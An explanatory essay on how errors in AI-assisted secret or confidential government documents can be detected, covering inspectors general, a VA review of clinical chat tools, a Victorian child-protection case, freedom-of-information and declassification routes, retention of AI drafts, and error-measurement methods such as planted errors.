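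Inspectors general usually can't order an agency to do anything. They make recommendations, and the agency decides whether to follow them. NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), by the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American eavesdropping agency, counts 228 recommendations that the agency had yet to carry out, including one from March 2011. The NSA had agreed to every recommendation from the latest six months, so agencies evidently agree to recommendations much more readily than they carry them out.

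### Samples and systems

Inspectors general normally pick a programme, study its rules and look at a sample of its work, often long after anyone used it. They rarely check whether a particular document is true. The audit of the FBI's surveillance applications was unusual because it traced individual statements to their evidence, but it covered only 29 applications.

A more typical example is a review that the inspector general of the intelligence community must carry out every two years. Inspectors check whether officials put the right classification markings on a representative sample of finished intelligence reports from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists the latest of these reviews as complete by March 2026. It covers fiscal year 2023, so even the newest reports in it were at least two years old. A report with correct markings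 could also pass even if its contents were false.

Sampling can expose a bad habit without finding most of the errors it caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency writes 5,000 AI-assisted reports a year and that 100 of them contain a fabrication. An inspector who picks 50 reports at random and checks them perfectly has about a 64% chance of finding at least one bad report. On average she will find one, and the other 99 will stay in use unless the agency looks for them. One confirmed fabrication might persuade the agency to check all its reports differently, which would make the inspection worthwhile, but the change would come too late for anyone who had already acted on a bad report.

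The right of access is also weaker in practice than in law. By law, the intelligence community's inspector general has "direct access" to information from all 18 of the community's agencies and offices, however secret it is. But the inspector general's office (IC OIG) says it has no technical connection to most records outside the Director's own office, so its staff have to ask for them. Sometimes they have to ask a unit close to, or even led by, the people under investigation. IC OIG reported "substantive delays" in getting information in the six months to March 2026, and put the details in the classified version of its report.

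### Hotlines

A whistleblower can lead an inspector general to an error that checking a sample of documents would probably miss. An analyst whose boss ignores her objection to a classified draft can legally raise the objection with the inspector general.

The intelligence community's hotline received 1,177 new contacts in those six months, and IC OIG treated 318 of them as complaints. Seven people submitted an "urgent concern", a legal category for serious problems in intelligence work that employees can bring to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. A habit of sending out unchecked AI reports might qualify, but one wrong paragraph in an assessment probably would not.

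The complaints don't all reach one office. A 2019 law required IC OIG to set up a system for learning of relevant complaints made to individual agencies' inspectors general. So far only a few of those offices take part, and someone has to compile their reports by hand. If the same AI tool were misreading transcripts at three agencies, each agency's inspector general might receive one complaint and treat it as an isolated mistake.

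Potential whistleblowers also have to decide whether it is safe to call the hotline. NSA OIG closed six investigations into alleged retaliation against whistleblowers between October 2024 and March 2025, and didn't find retaliation in any of them. An analyst considering a call can't tell whether that is because the supervisors behaved properly or because retaliation is hard to prove.

### Clinical notes at Veterans Affairs

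The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. It gives its staff two general-purpose AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allows them to use both with patient information. A clinician pastes in details about a patient, tells the tool what to write, and can copy the result into the medical record.

The department's inspector general began examining this practice in October 2025 and had analysed the evidence by early February 2026. According to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), nobody at the department could measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care. The inspectors got some idea of this use from an internal app where staff share prompts, the instructions they give the AI. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing notes. The department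 didn't test these prompts or choose which ones staff should use.

Its most important finding was that the department had no way to identify records that AI had helped to create. If a doctor discovered that a popular prompt tended to drop allergies from patients' notes, the department couldn't find and correct the other notes that clinicians had written with it.

The inspectors also searched the system that staff use to report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This doesn't show that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and a safety manager would probably file a report according to what happened to the patient. If a chatbot's note left out an allergy and the patient had a reaction, the manager might report a medication error without mentioning the chatbot, or even knowing that one had been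 used. The AI lead at the department's patient safety centre told the inspectors that the problem was "very tricky" and that "we don't have the best answer yet."

VA OIG used a 2025 study of AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues to gauge how often such tools make errors. The AI invented material at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the inventions were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. It left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Multiplying these figures gives similar rates for serious inventions (about 0.7%) and serious omissions (about 0.6%), but omissions are harder to spot. The study didn't test the VA's tools, so the department's own rates could be higher or lower.

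The department was piloting a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note. It had classed the scribe as a "high-impact" use of AI, so it had to test the tool in advance, monitor it and make sure that people supervised it. The chat tools could do much the same job, but the department hadn't classed them as high-impact. Its AI leaders compared them to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write something new instead of finding existing pages.

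The leaders took this approach because White House guidance from 2025 told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. One leader described the aim as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level", which in a clinic is the individual doctor. A doctor who has just seen the patient is well placed to check the note, but she can't see when colleagues elsewhere are correcting the same mistake.

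In January 2026, three months into their review, the inspectors published VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short warning that the department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. They sent it to six congressional committees and subcommittees. The department then gave its patient safety centre a seat on one of its AI committees, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the error-reporting system, a change it had requested in 2025 without getting a decision.

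The final report, published in June, recommended that the department define which clinical uses of the chat tools it allows, consider giving them the same safeguards as the Scribe, and make AI part of its existing safety monitoring. The department accepted the second and third recommendations and accepted the first "in principle". Its target for all three is April 2027, 18 months after the inspectors started work. The department also promised "transparency mechanisms" but didn't commit to labelling the notes.

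VA OIG lists policies, internal documents, meeting minutes and interviews with leaders among its evidence, but no patients' notes. It shows that the department couldn't trace AI errors, but doesn't estimate how many there were. A follow-up could compare a few hundred notes that clinicians know they wrote with AI with recordings or transcripts of the appointments.

The inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They disclosed this, used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and checked the output against the source material. This is better practice than they found in the clinics. Checking an AI summary against its source is a good way to find invented content, but it is likely to miss omissions unless someone rereads the whole transcript. The inspectors also decided that their own use wasn't high-impact, because AI was not the main basis for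 their decisions, reasoning that a doctor could easily apply to her notes.

### A child-protection report in Victoria

In about September 2023, a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a confidential report for the Children's Court. The report was about a young child whose parents had been charged in relation to sexual offences, though not against the child. Courts use these reports to decide whether a child needs protection and what kind.

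*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's information commissioner (OVIC), describes a contradiction in the worker's report. One passage recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage counted the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that the parents had provided, as a sign of how well they supported the child's development. The contradiction was visible from the report alone, but the worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off.

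A lawyer from the same department read the report about a week later, on the day of another hearing, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used because of the strange language and weak assessment of risk. The department investigated, withdrew the report, sent the court a new one and told the people affected. OVIC found that the mistakes hadn't changed any decision by the department or the court. But the report contained a material error, because the mistakes made the danger to the child look smaller than it was, which could have affected where the child lived.

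The parents were perhaps the outsiders who knew most about the facts, but they had little reason to object to a report that made them look better. In court, the person a document harms usually has a strong motive to find its mistakes, but a young child can't look for them.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT, saying it saved time and made the work look more professional, but denied entering any personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had entered some. It couldn't confirm this, because an employer can see that someone visited the ChatGPT website but not what they typed there. Other team members had known for at least three or four months that the worker was using ChatGPT.

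The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and glowing descriptions of parents. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from AI or from a careless colleague, so the true number could be well above or below 100. They thought none of the other documents was as dangerous as the first. OVIC read nine examples and agreed about those, but relied on the department's judgment for the rest.

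The lawyer caught the report largely because it sounded wrong. This kind of detection was always unreliable, and it must be getting harder as models get better at imitating an office's usual style. The same report written in 2026 might use Australian spelling and the department's vocabulary and still be wrong about the doll.

OVIC has a power that American inspectors general usually lack. It can issue a binding notice, and it is a criminal offence not to comply. In September 2024 it ordered the department to take six actions:

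1. Tell child-protection staff not to use outside AI text tools for their work.
2. Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
3. Scan regularly for similar tools and block those too.
4. Keep these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot.
5. Notify OVIC as it completed each of these steps.
6. Report on how well the measures were working, four times over the following two years.

The department accepted that it had broken two of the state's privacy principles, but claimed that the investigation hadn't found anyone using generative AI to write material for sensitive cases. OVIC pointed out in the published report that it had. If the report had stayed secret, the department's version might have been the only one other people heard.

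Blocking chatbots on the office network can't stop someone from using one on their own phone, and it doesn't help a manager notice a contradiction. OVIC was probably still right to require it, since the department had little idea what its staff were doing. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the chief information officer asked them how they used AI, ten replied. OVIC's notice required the blocks to stay in place until 5 November 2026, and there seems to be no public account of what the department has done since.

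### Secret reports about secret work

The public can read the reports on the VA and the Victorian department, but when an inspector general examines classified work, the findings are often classified too. The public then can't judge how good the check was or whether the agency passed.

On 10 February 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, had integrated the AI system Maven. The report is classified, but DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a June memo announcing a check on recommendations still open from five earlier reports, gives its title and date. (The inspector general has used both "DoD" and "DoW" since the Department of Defense took the secondary name Department of War.) Outsiders can infer from the memo that the inspectors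 wanted something about Maven changed and that the work wasn't finished by late June, but they can't tell whether the change concerned false identifications or missing paperwork.

Another of the five reports, from August 2023, is also classified. It covers how the Pentagon's intelligence agencies use human language technology, which is software that processes speech and text, for example by transcribing or translating it. This report may be more relevant to AI-written documents than the Maven report, since a translation error can pass directly into an intelligence assessment.

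It is unclear whether inspectors general ever finished a report on AI at the NSA. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced in August 2020 that the Pentagon's inspector general would examine AI in signals intelligence, the agency's work of intercepting communications. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the office ended this evaluation in July 2021 and restarted it the next month with the NSA's own inspector general. DoD OIG and NSA OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced the new version. More than five years later, neither office seems to have said publicly how it ended, so the inspectors may have finished a classified report or dropped the project again.

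The NSA's inspector general later completed a separate audit of AI that Congress had required by law. The public summary gives the result in one sentence, which mentions opportunities to "strengthen governance and oversight of AI capabilities". The auditors were to examine the agency's efforts to adopt AI for collecting and analysing intelligence, whether the agency had carried out the relevant law, and anything that was slowing adoption. None of these aims required them to find out how often AI had put false information into a report.

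Members of Congress can read more than the public can, and they sometimes act on what they read. The intelligence community's inspector general says its discussions with Congress about AI at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence led to several new provisions in the intelligence law for 2026. So a secret audit can still get a problem fixed. But if the auditors misunderstand how an AI system works, outside specialists who can't read the audit won't be able to point out the mistake.

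An inspector general could publish more without exposing any secrets. The public version of the Maven report could include how many outputs the inspectors compared with the evidence and how many were wrong, but leave out what the images showed. The FBI audit similarly gave the number and types of errors in applications whose targets are still secret.

### The dismissals of 2025

Inspectors general have to criticise the government that employs them, so it matters how easily the President can remove them. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them. In *Undoing Accountability*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Pasternak (2026) counts at least four more dismissals since then. Barack Obama and Joe Biden each removed one.

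A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before dismissing an inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed inspectors general without doing either. Eight of them sued, and that September Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*. She didn't reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. She put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in a different case about the president's power to dismiss officials.

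The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". The government argued in court that limits on the President's power to remove inspectors general are unconstitutional. If that argument prevails, the President will not even have to give notice before removing one.

Some later removals came soon after an inspector general had criticised the administration. The inspector general of the US Agency for International Development warned on 10 February 2025 that staff cuts had weakened the monitoring of humanitarian aid, and Trump dismissed him the next day. In May, the acting inspector general at the Department of Education told Congress in a letter that officials were withholding documents and staff from her office, and she lost the post less than two weeks later. Other inspectors general almost certainly saw the risk of writing a similar letter.

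The offices have also lost staff. Pasternak reports a drop of about 12% overall and as much as 30% in at least one office. Public Citizen opposes much of what the administration does, but these figures come from federal workforce data. Comparing documents with their evidence takes a lot of staff time, so it is a likely candidate for cuts.

The administration has since filled several of the posts that matter most for secret documents, including those at the CIA, the Pentagon and the intelligence community as a whole. According to *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, from the presidential-power newsletter Executive Functions, the new inspectors general are generally unusually close to the President or to the heads of their agencies. Broadwater (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* that some have turned to investigating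 alleged fraud in state governments instead of scrutinising their own agencies.

Platte Moring, the Pentagon's new inspector general, froze a staff proposal to review how the military chose its targets when it attacked boats suspected of carrying cocaine. According to a New York Times report cited by Executive Functions, he wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review "could become highly political". The review would probably have had to examine the intelligence behind the attacks. If a false statement in an intelligence report led to a strike on the wrong boat, the review would have been one of the few checks that could have found the error.

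### Critical reports since then

Executive Functions calls the conventional view that Trump now controls the inspectors general "largely, but not entirely, correct". Several have continued to investigate senior members of the administration. The inspector general for Homeland Security, whom Trump appointed in his first term, examined a $220 million advertising campaign under Secretary Kristi Noem. The new inspector general at the Department of Labor has investigated Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer, and two of her senior aides have resigned.

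The Homeland Security case also supports the critics. In March 2026 the inspector general told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work, and Pasternak reports that it had revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases. He could complain openly and kept his job, but an inspector general can't check much without access to the records. Executive Functions suggests that he may have got as far as he did because the White House already wanted Noem out.

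The Pentagon's inspector general also completed a report on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss a military operation. DoD OIG (2025) covered how officials handle and mark classified information, and recommended no further training because a companion report had already recommended it. Executive Functions calls the report very critical of Hegseth and expresses surprise that he let it go ahead. Steven Stebbins was acting inspector general at the time, and the leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the investigation. Moring has apparently had no such request about the boats.

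A 2022 law limits the President's choice of who takes over when an inspector general leaves. Normally the deputy does. The President may choose someone else, but only a senior employee of an inspector general's office, and he has to give Congress his reasons. The newsletter Executive Functions finds that the administration has mostly followed these rules, while insisting that Congress can't limit the President's power to remove officials. Most Senate-confirmed inspector general posts were vacant when the piece appeared, and career officials were running many of those offices. The newsletter argues that this is better for independent oversight than filling every vacancy with a political ally.

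The VA report is more counter-evidence. The department's inspector general, Cheryl Mason, used to be a senior adviser to its Secretary, yet her office found that the department had given clinicians AI tools "without implementing oversight or safeguards". But a report about medical notes doesn't threaten anyone very powerful. Investigating an AI-assisted intelligence report would be a much harder test if the President had publicly repeated a false claim from it.

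### Britain, Canada and Australia

Watchdogs in some allied countries are harder to remove. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees how the intelligence agencies use surveillance, serves a fixed term. Removing the commissioner takes a vote in both Houses of Parliament, except in a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security also has a fixed term, and the government can't end it early just because it dislikes a report. Members of Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency hold office during good behaviour, so the government needs cause to dismiss them.

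Canada's agency also has a wider remit than an American inspector general. It can follow a national security matter through any federal department, and the law entitles it to almost any document except cabinet confidences. If one department's AI tool misread an intercept and another department acted on the result, the same reviewers could examine both the error and the action. In the United States, two or more inspectors general would have to agree on who should investigate. IC OIG complains that such arrangements often work badly and has asked Congress for the power to set binding procedures.

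Judges in the British commissioner's office review most surveillance warrants before they take effect, which inspectors general generally don't do. This gives the judges a chance to stop a bad warrant. A panel of technical experts advises the commissioner on how changing technology affects surveillance, which should help when AI has produced some of the evidence. But the judges depend on the agencies for the facts, and MI5's false evidence about the informant X appears to have misled the commissioner too.

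## Freedom of information and delayed release

Inspectors general can read a secret document while officials are still using it, but the public has to wait until someone releases it. *Delayed release* is publication after officials have finished using a document, through an information request, a declassification review or an archive rule. People who choose to read it can then find mistakes, as long as the document survives and officials don't black out the parts that contain them.

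### Information requests

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for a record. The agency normally has 20 working days to reply, and it can withhold material under nine exemptions, including those for national security, personal privacy and internal deliberation. Agencies received 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025 and ended the year with a backlog of about 340,000, up 27% from the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Simple requests took 49 days on average, and three-quarters of complex ones took 100 days or less. When agencies considered whether exemptions applied, they released everything in 19% of cases, part in 75% and nothing in 6%.

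These figures make FOIA look more useful for secret documents than it is. Sixty per cent of the requests went to the Department of Homeland Security, many from people seeking their own immigration files. The national security exemption made up only 0.21% of the exemptions agencies cited. "Part of the material" could also mean anything from a report with one name missing to a page with one sentence left.

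The waits will probably get longer. The number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 large agencies fell by 16% in a year, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A long wait can also end with no answer. In August 2025 the Energy Department moved to drop requests from before October 2024 unless the requesters emailed that they were still interested, as Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025) reports. Requesters can appeal a refusal, but the backlog of appeals more than doubled in fiscal 2025, to 11,652. The Department of Justice summary doesn't include how often an appeal leads to more being released.

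In Britain, someone whose request fails can ask the department for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner. The Commissioner received more than 10,000 complaints in 2025/26, up over 40%, according to Local Government Lawyer. Central government answered 89% of requests on time in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Of the requests that could be answered, it granted 37% in full and refused 32% in full. This helps little with intelligence assessments, because MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ are outside the Freedom of Information Act.

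Freedom of information requests to British government departments rose by 21% in 2025. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *Asking for more* that AI is probably one cause, since people who ask a chatbot for advice may learn that they can make a request. AI might also help agencies keep up. The US State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for declassification by June 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the American classification system.

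### Declassification reviews

Anyone who wants a particular classified document can ask for a *mandatory declassification review*, which requires the agency that wrote it to consider whether it still needs to be secret. The request must describe the document well enough for staff to find it. This is a serious obstacle to finding AI errors, because outsiders rarely know that a particular secret assessment exists.

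If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is made up of officials from several departments. A requester can also go to the panel if the agency takes more than a year to make its first decision, or more than 180 days to answer an appeal. The panel's decisions bind the whole government, and only the President can overturn them, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

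The panel often releases more than agencies want to. In fiscal year 2024 it ruled on 33 documents that agencies had withheld in whole or in part. It declassified 20 in full and six in part, and left seven as they were. These documents came from only 14 appeals, so the proportion could easily differ in another year, but it suggests that agencies keep a good deal secret unnecessarily. A second review by the same agency can also release more. The Black Vault's *Iraq Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a collection of declassified papers, includes the 2002 estimate that few members of Congress read before voting on the war. The CIA released a heavily redacted copy in 2004, and a mandatory review ten years later produced a much fuller one.

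The panel had about 1,200 appeals pending in 2024. That year it decided 14, closed 44 as invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. At that rate, it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. Agencies cause much of the delay. According to ISOO, more than half of the appeals pending in August 2026 had reached the panel because an agency had missed a deadline. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers dominates the process, and recommended penalties for agencies that don't hand over records within a reasonable time.

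In August 2026, ISOO (2026) issued rules that let the panel send cases back to agencies that had missed their deadlines. The agency then gets up to another year to make a first decision. This may clear the panel's docket but do little for someone who has already waited ten years. More promisingly, the panel will look for rulings that can settle several appeals at once and will check that agencies apply them to similar documents.

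In March 2026, in response to an appeal from 2015, the panel released parts of a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons, the CIA's *Iraq* (1999). According to its full title, the assessment covers Iraq's capabilities "After Operation Desert Fox", an American and British bombing campaign in December 1998. ISOO's announcement of the release, *ISCAP Appeal 2015-007* (2026), describes it as covering the period before the operation. The slip is harmless, but anyone can now find it by comparing the two documents.

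### The 25-year and 20-year rules

An official who classifies information sets a date for its release, up to 25 years ahead. If the official sets no date, the default is ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) provides the main backstop by automatically declassifying records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them.

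Agencies have many ways to prevent automatic declassification. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* explains that an agency's head can exempt specific information on any of nine grounds. Agencies can keep some information classified for 50 years, particularly if it would identify a human source, and can seek permission to keep it classified beyond 75. In 2026 the appeals panel upheld the secrecy of a 1963 telegram to protect human intelligence, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026* (2026). David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* describes how President Clinton ordered automatic declassification in 1995, but later orders postponed the deadlines and added exemptions, and the public saw relatively few high-level records.

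British departments have to transfer the records they select for permanent preservation to the National Archives within 20 years. The government phased in this limit, down from 30 years, over about a decade from 2013. Departments can keep sensitive records for longer with a minister's approval, and the intelligence agencies have a blanket approval to keep theirs. MI5 still transfers some old files, which it selects itself.

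### Documents that no route reaches

The 25-year rule covers only records that officials consider permanently valuable, which are a few per cent of the total. Agencies destroy most of the others on a schedule. A routine AI-assisted report that helped put someone on a watch list might be destroyed within a few years, long before anyone outside the agency could ask about it.

FOIA doesn't cover the courts or Congress, so it can't be used to obtain a sealed warrant application from a court's files. Congress has exempted the CIA's operational files from most searches. Nuclear weapons design data are secret by statute, so the 25-year rule doesn't apply to them. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. ISOO reports that in 2026 the appeals panel upheld two such replies from the CIA, one of them in an appeal dating from 2013.

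Most confidential documents are in private hands, where these laws don't apply. Nobody can use FOIA to get a law firm's advice or an arbitration award, and no archive is due to release them later. The public will see an AI error in one of these documents only if the people involved disclose it, someone leaks the document, or the dispute ends up in open court.

### What survives a 25-year wait

Suppose an analyst uses AI to write the report on the imaginary foreign factory, finishes it on 1 March 2026, and doesn't notice that the draft leaves out the informant who said the factory made fertiliser. Officials read the report and have the factory bombed within 90 days. If no exemption applies, the report stays classified until 31 December 2051, more than 25 years after the bombing.

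Readers in 2051 may find some errors more easily than readers in 2026 would have. The factory's records might be open by then, and historians will probably know whether the country ever had chemical weapons. But the informant's report is the kind of document that agencies keep secret for 50 years or more. If the assessment comes out without it, readers might learn that the conclusion was wrong without learning that the agency had evidence against it.

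It is too late to correct the decision. The government could compensate the families of people who died, and historians could fix their books. The agency could also trace later assessments that relied on the false claim, but officials will already have used those assessments to make other decisions.

Other authors can still learn from the mistake, although some lessons go out of date. A warning about confirmation bias will be as useful in 2051 as it is now, but a warning that a particular chatbot tends to drop evidence that doesn't fit will be useless, because nobody will have used that chatbot for decades. AI models change so fast that even a two-year delay can make this kind of lesson obsolete. An agency that finds such a pattern should tell its own staff at once, and it could often tell the public too without releasing the document.

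Deterrence depends on what the analyst expects to happen to her. If she is 35 now, she will be 60 when the file opens and may have retired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the agency keeping and releasing a legible copy is one in two, the chance of a reader then finding the error is one in ten, and the chance of her name being visible is one in three. The chance that anyone publicly connects her with the mistake is then one in 60. It is probably lower for a CIA analyst, because the law allows the agency to withhold its employees' names.

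Senior officials have more reason to worry. Their names usually stay in the released version, and many of them care how historians will judge them. But they may respond by writing less down instead of checking more carefully. A release after 18 months would deter everyone much more effectively, because most of the people responsible would still be in their jobs.

### Errors that came out decades later

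On 4 August 1964, American officials believed that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin for the second time in three days. President Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and three days later Congress voted to let him use force in Southeast Asia. People doubted the second attack almost from the start, but the intercepted messages that seemed to prove it were secret.

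Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later reexamined the intercepts and concluded that there had been no second attack. He found that the agency's reports had left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts, most of which didn't fit the account of a second attack. In one crucial translation, the North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two ships", where the original intercept apparently had "two comrades". Hanyok thought that someone had combined two separate messages, probably about the earlier, real battle. He couldn't find the original Vietnamese text, so nobody can be sure how the mistake happened.

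The agency had changed a word, merged two sources and left out contrary evidence, all errors that AI could make too. Outside readers couldn't have found them from the finished reports. An insider with access to the raw material did, and he described them in a classified journal in 2001, nearly 37 years after the air strikes. The public couldn't read his article until late 2005. The New York Times reported that officials had held it back partly because they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence on Iraq. The agency said it had wanted to publish the article together with related documents.

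In the other case, the release of a secret report cast doubt on what the government had told a court about it. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, killing nine people, three of their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, arguing that disclosure would harm national security. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* without reading the report, and the government still relies on that ruling to keep evidence out of court.

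The Air Force declassified the accident report in the 1990s. In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, came across a website that sold old accident reports and bought a copy. It contained hardly anything about the secret equipment on board, but it described an engine fire and showed that the aircraft lacked heat shields the Air Force had ordered crews to fit. The families went back to court and lost, because the judges thought the government's original secrecy claim could have referred to the workings of the bomber, which was still in service in 1953. It is therefore disputed whether officials misled the Supreme Court. Even so, declassification let Loether examine a file that she had a strong reason to read and that no agency would have thought to ask her to review.

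Historians tend to study famous decisions, so these cases don't show how often readers find errors after a delayed release. A mistaken report about an obscure factory might sit in an open archive for another 50 years without anyone requesting it.

### Keeping the AI draft

Hanyok could compare the finished reports with most of the original intercepts, but a historian who finds an unsupported claim in a document from 2026 will need more than the source material. Suppose the released report on the factory mentions a visit by the defence minister, and nothing in the file supports it. An analyst might have misheard a colleague, a clerk might have lost the source, or an AI system might have invented the visit. The historian can tell these apart only if the agency saved a record of how it used the AI.

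| What the agency kept | What a later reader could find out |
|---|---|
| The analyst's prompts and the documents the model searched | Whether the model had any evidence for the visit |
| The model's unedited answer | Whether the visit came from the model or from a person |
| The model's name and version | Which other reports might have the same problem |
| Later drafts, with the editors' names | Who had a chance to catch it |

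Running the old model again is a poor substitute for records kept at the time. The company may have withdrawn the model by the time the document is released, and a model can give different answers to the same question. After only a few weeks, the police in Birmingham couldn't fully reconstruct what they had learned about Amsterdam, partly because an officer had disposed of his notes.

Whether the public can get such records under information law is a fairly new question. In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained through an information request. He had asked the chatbot why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department at first refused the request because the history mixed personal and official use, then released the official part when the magazine narrowed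 its request. The decision doesn't bind anyone else because it came from a department, not a court. But it fits the Information Commissioner's long-standing position that information law covers official information even when officials hold it in private email or messaging accounts.

In Washington State, the cities of Everett and Bellingham released thousands of pages of their staff's ChatGPT logs under the public records law. The public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported in August 2025 that staff had used the chatbot for emails to residents, letters from the mayor and policy documents. Because the cities released the logs and not only the finished documents, readers could compare the prompts with the final text.

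A right to see records is worth little if staff may delete them first. Australia's national archives tells federal agencies that records they create with AI fall under the same archive law as any others, but someone must still decide which prompts and drafts to keep. US federal rules allow agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, such as working files, once the final version exists and nobody needs them for business. An official could reasonably treat an AI draft as one of these. Saving every chat would be expensive and would make useful records hard to find among thousands of minor requests, such as shortening an email. It makes more sense to require agencies to save the chats used for documents that could lead to an arrest, a military operation or the removal of a child.

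An American agency that keeps its prompts can probably still withhold many of them for years under the exemption for internal deliberation. That exemption doesn't cover records that were at least 25 years old when someone requested them. A historian in 2051 might therefore have a better right to today's prompts than a journalist has now, but only if the agency decides to save them.

Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, writes a police report from the camera's audio. An officer then edits the text and copies it into the force's system. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that the tool didn't save the original draft. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

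Axon's position has some merit, because officers have always discarded rough drafts and the officer who signs a report is responsible for every word of it. But an officer's own rough draft comes from memory, whereas an AI draft may contain things that nobody saw. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software when it produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, apparently because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any officer would delete that, but if the software had picked up a threat from a television, the officer might have left it in. Without the draft, a defence lawyer would struggle to show that the software had introduced it.

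A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the final version. They must also disclose that they used AI, and record who used it and which audio or video the draft was based on. The law doesn't make the drafts public, but it allows a court, an auditor or a much later reader to compare the first draft with the final report.

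## Measuring errors in documents that stay secret

An agency that keeps its source files and AI drafts can measure how often its secret documents are wrong, without waiting 25 years for historians to check them. This is useful because few known errors could mean either that the documents are accurate or that the checkers miss a lot. Staff won't find out which is true from day-to-day reading. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, about AI summaries of medical records, that an error rate of a few per cent is too low to notice one document at a time but adds up over thousands.

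The agency could plant errors, have two people review the same documents separately, audit a random sample in depth, or test its AI on material that outsiders can read. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

### Planted errors

Suppose someone adds 50 false statements to a set of drafts, and the usual reviewers catch 35 of them, a detection rate of 70%. The reviewers also find 14 real errors. If they are equally good at spotting both kinds, the drafts contained about 20 real errors (14 divided by 0.7), and about six remain. With only 50 false statements in the test, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors between 17 and 25.

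Airports do this on a large scale. Many X-ray machines add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then record whether the security officer reports it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projected threats, which 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Officers who did well with the projected threats were more likely to find the real items, so the projections measure a useful skill. But the officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones.

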